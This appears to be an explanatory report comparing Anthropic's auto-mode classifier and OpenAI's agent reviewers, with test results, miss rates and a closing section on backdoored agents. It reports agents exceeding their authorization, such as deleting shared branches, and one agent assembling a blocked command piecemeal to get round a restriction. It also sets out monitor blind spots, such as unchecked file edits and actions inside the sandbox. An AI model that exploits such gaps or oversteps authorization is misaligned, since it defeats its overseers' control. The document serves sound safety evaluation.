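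Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that some actions skip the classifier, including reading files and editing files inside the project. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go through it. The classifier's first stage outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, a second stage examines the same material and reasons before deciding.

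The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to judge a dangerous action safe, or the tool results, which might contain injected instructions. When Anthropic included both, the classifier missed more unauthorised actions. It missed the fewest when given only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

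The tests used 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, 52 real *overeager* actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data. An overeager agent tries to help but does more than the user authorised, for example by deleting a project's shared branches when asked to "clean up old branches".

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
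| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cleared about 95% of the false alarms but also released about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught. With $p$ at roughly 0.085, a second stage ten times as expensive as the first would raise the average cost to only 1.85 times that of the first stage alone. The 17% is uncertain because it represents only about nine actions, and the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 30%.

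In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

False alarms would still accumulate over a long run, but each one disrupts the task only slightly, because the classifier returns its reason for the refusal and the agent usually finds another way. Auto mode brings in the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. This makes a stricter monitor tolerable, but it also gives a backdoored agent several attempts at the same harm.

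#### Comparison with human approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares how often the classifier and people block dangerous commands. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

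The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so developers working on their own projects might be more careful. Anthropic reports that real users approve 97% of permission prompts, which suggests that they approve out of habit but doesn't prove it, because most prompts are for harmless actions. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Real sessions showed a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But this was not a controlled experiment, and people may have used the two modes for different kinds of work.

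### Why the miss rates differ so widely

An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), produced much worse results. It gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files without precise limits. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far.

This is partly because the classifier never checked many of the actions. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a clean-up task, it often edited a file to get the same result. But even among the actions it checked, the classifier missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of legitimate ones.

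Yang, Zhou and colleagues used the same tasks in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (November 2026) and found a more important cause. Three coding agents together took 143 unauthorized actions, 132 of which broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the tools' output. For instance, a user asked an agent to delete old files from certain experiments. The benchmark's reference answer allowed the agent to delete only that user's files, but the request didn't mention this limit.

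Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and reran the classifiers on the same actions. Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and the share of legitimate actions it blocked fell from 42% to 2%. The main problem was therefore missing information about what the user allowed. When the agents redid all the tasks with the rules stated, none proposed an action the user had not allowed.

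| Test of auto mode | Cases | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: synthetic data theft | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Anthropic: clearly dangerous commands | 1,053 | 11% |
| Anthropic: real overeager actions | 52 | 17% |
| Yang and colleagues: ambiguous requests, during the tasks | 24 | 54% |
| Yang and colleagues: the same actions, judged again | 24 | 67% |
| Yang and colleagues: the same actions, with the rules stated | 24 | 8% |

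The classifier's decisions also vary when it is given the same actions again. It missed 13 of the 24 actions during the tasks, then 10 and 16 when Yang and colleagues resubmitted them unchanged. With so few actions, the 54% in the table is only a rough estimate.

Replacing the usual classifier with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't solve the problem. Misses fell to one in 24, but only because the model refused every second-stage request, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, Claude Code blocked 134, up from 23 with the usual classifier.

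Hiding tool results from the classifier can also make it miss harmful actions. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the result of an earlier search. Yang and colleagues tested this with a common checking procedure and several models. Even when given the rules, the models missed 60% of the cancellations that went too far. When they could also read the tool results, they missed 4%. None of these tests put injected text in what the classifier read, so they don't show whether the gain would outweigh the risk of manipulation.

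### OpenAI's reviews before and after the agent acts

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes how OpenAI reviewed its internal coding agents as of March 2026. GPT-5.4 Thinking read each session within 30 minutes of its end, including the agent's reasoning and all tool results, and sent suspicious cases to people. It had the evidence that Claude Code's classifier lacks, but it could not prevent harmful actions because it reviewed them only after the session had ended.

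In five months, the system reviewed tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, or about seven a day, which is few enough for people to investigate. Many of these alerts came from OpenAI's own tests, and the system raised no alerts of the highest severity outside those tests.

One agent that had been denied access tried to get round the restriction by building a command in small pieces, so that no single step looked suspicious. A monitor that reads the whole session is well placed to notice this. OpenAI then changed the agent's instructions, which had encouraged such behaviour, and similar incidents became less common. A review that comes too late to prevent harm in the current session can therefore still prevent it in future ones.

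The number of alerts is weak evidence of how many incidents the system missed. The system flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but employees would mostly report what they happened to notice. According to Tarre, OpenAI could not yet confidently measure the miss rate on real traffic.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes a system with more layers. It starts with probes of the model's activations, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. If each layer passes on only the cases that look suspicious, the average cost is

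$$c_1 + p_1c_2 + p_1p_2c_3 + \dots$$

where $p_1$ is the share of cases that the first layer passes on, $p_2$ the share of those that the second passes on, and so on. This would make it affordable to use a slow and thorough investigator on a few cases. The stated aim is now to let people intervene before an incident escalates, which calls for faster detection than a review up to half an hour after the session.

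OpenAI also checks some actions before the agent takes them. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), a second agent reviews actions that would leave the *sandbox*, the restricted area in which the coding agent Codex may work freely. The sandbox serves as a first stage that uses almost no compute. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside it. The reviewer checked the other 720 ($p = 0.072$) and denied seven. In four of these cases the agent found a safer way to continue, and in three it stopped and asked the user.

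Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Yang and colleagues found that a later version of the reviewer missed 78 of 84 actions that went too far on the ambiguous tasks. The lack of stated rules again explains most of the difference. Even with the rules stated, the reviewer in one test approved 16 of the 30 medium-risk actions it had recognised as poorly authorised, usually because their effects seemed limited or reversible.

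### What these systems would do about a backdoor

Anthropic tuned the classifier in its auto mode to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes. OpenAI reviews its internal agents for actions that conflict with the user's intent or the company's rules. Neither system was built to find backdoors, and neither company has published a test on a backdoored agent. Both companies also trained the agents they monitor, so they have much less reason to suspect a planted trigger than someone who downloads an agent from a stranger.

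Auto mode might well stop the .txt backdoor. The deletion is a shell command, so it goes to the classifier, which treats joined commands as one action and compares them with the user's request. An innocent-sounding thought from the agent could not affect the result, because the classifier does not receive the agent's thoughts.

A backdoor that plants a security flaw in the project's own code would probably get through. Claude Code's classifier doesn't check edits to project files, and Codex's reviewer doesn't check actions inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent with hidden intentions could exploit this gap or make a harmful request look ordinary, and they recommend additional kinds of monitoring. OpenAI's review after the session does cover such edits, but the reviewer would have to recognise the flaw.
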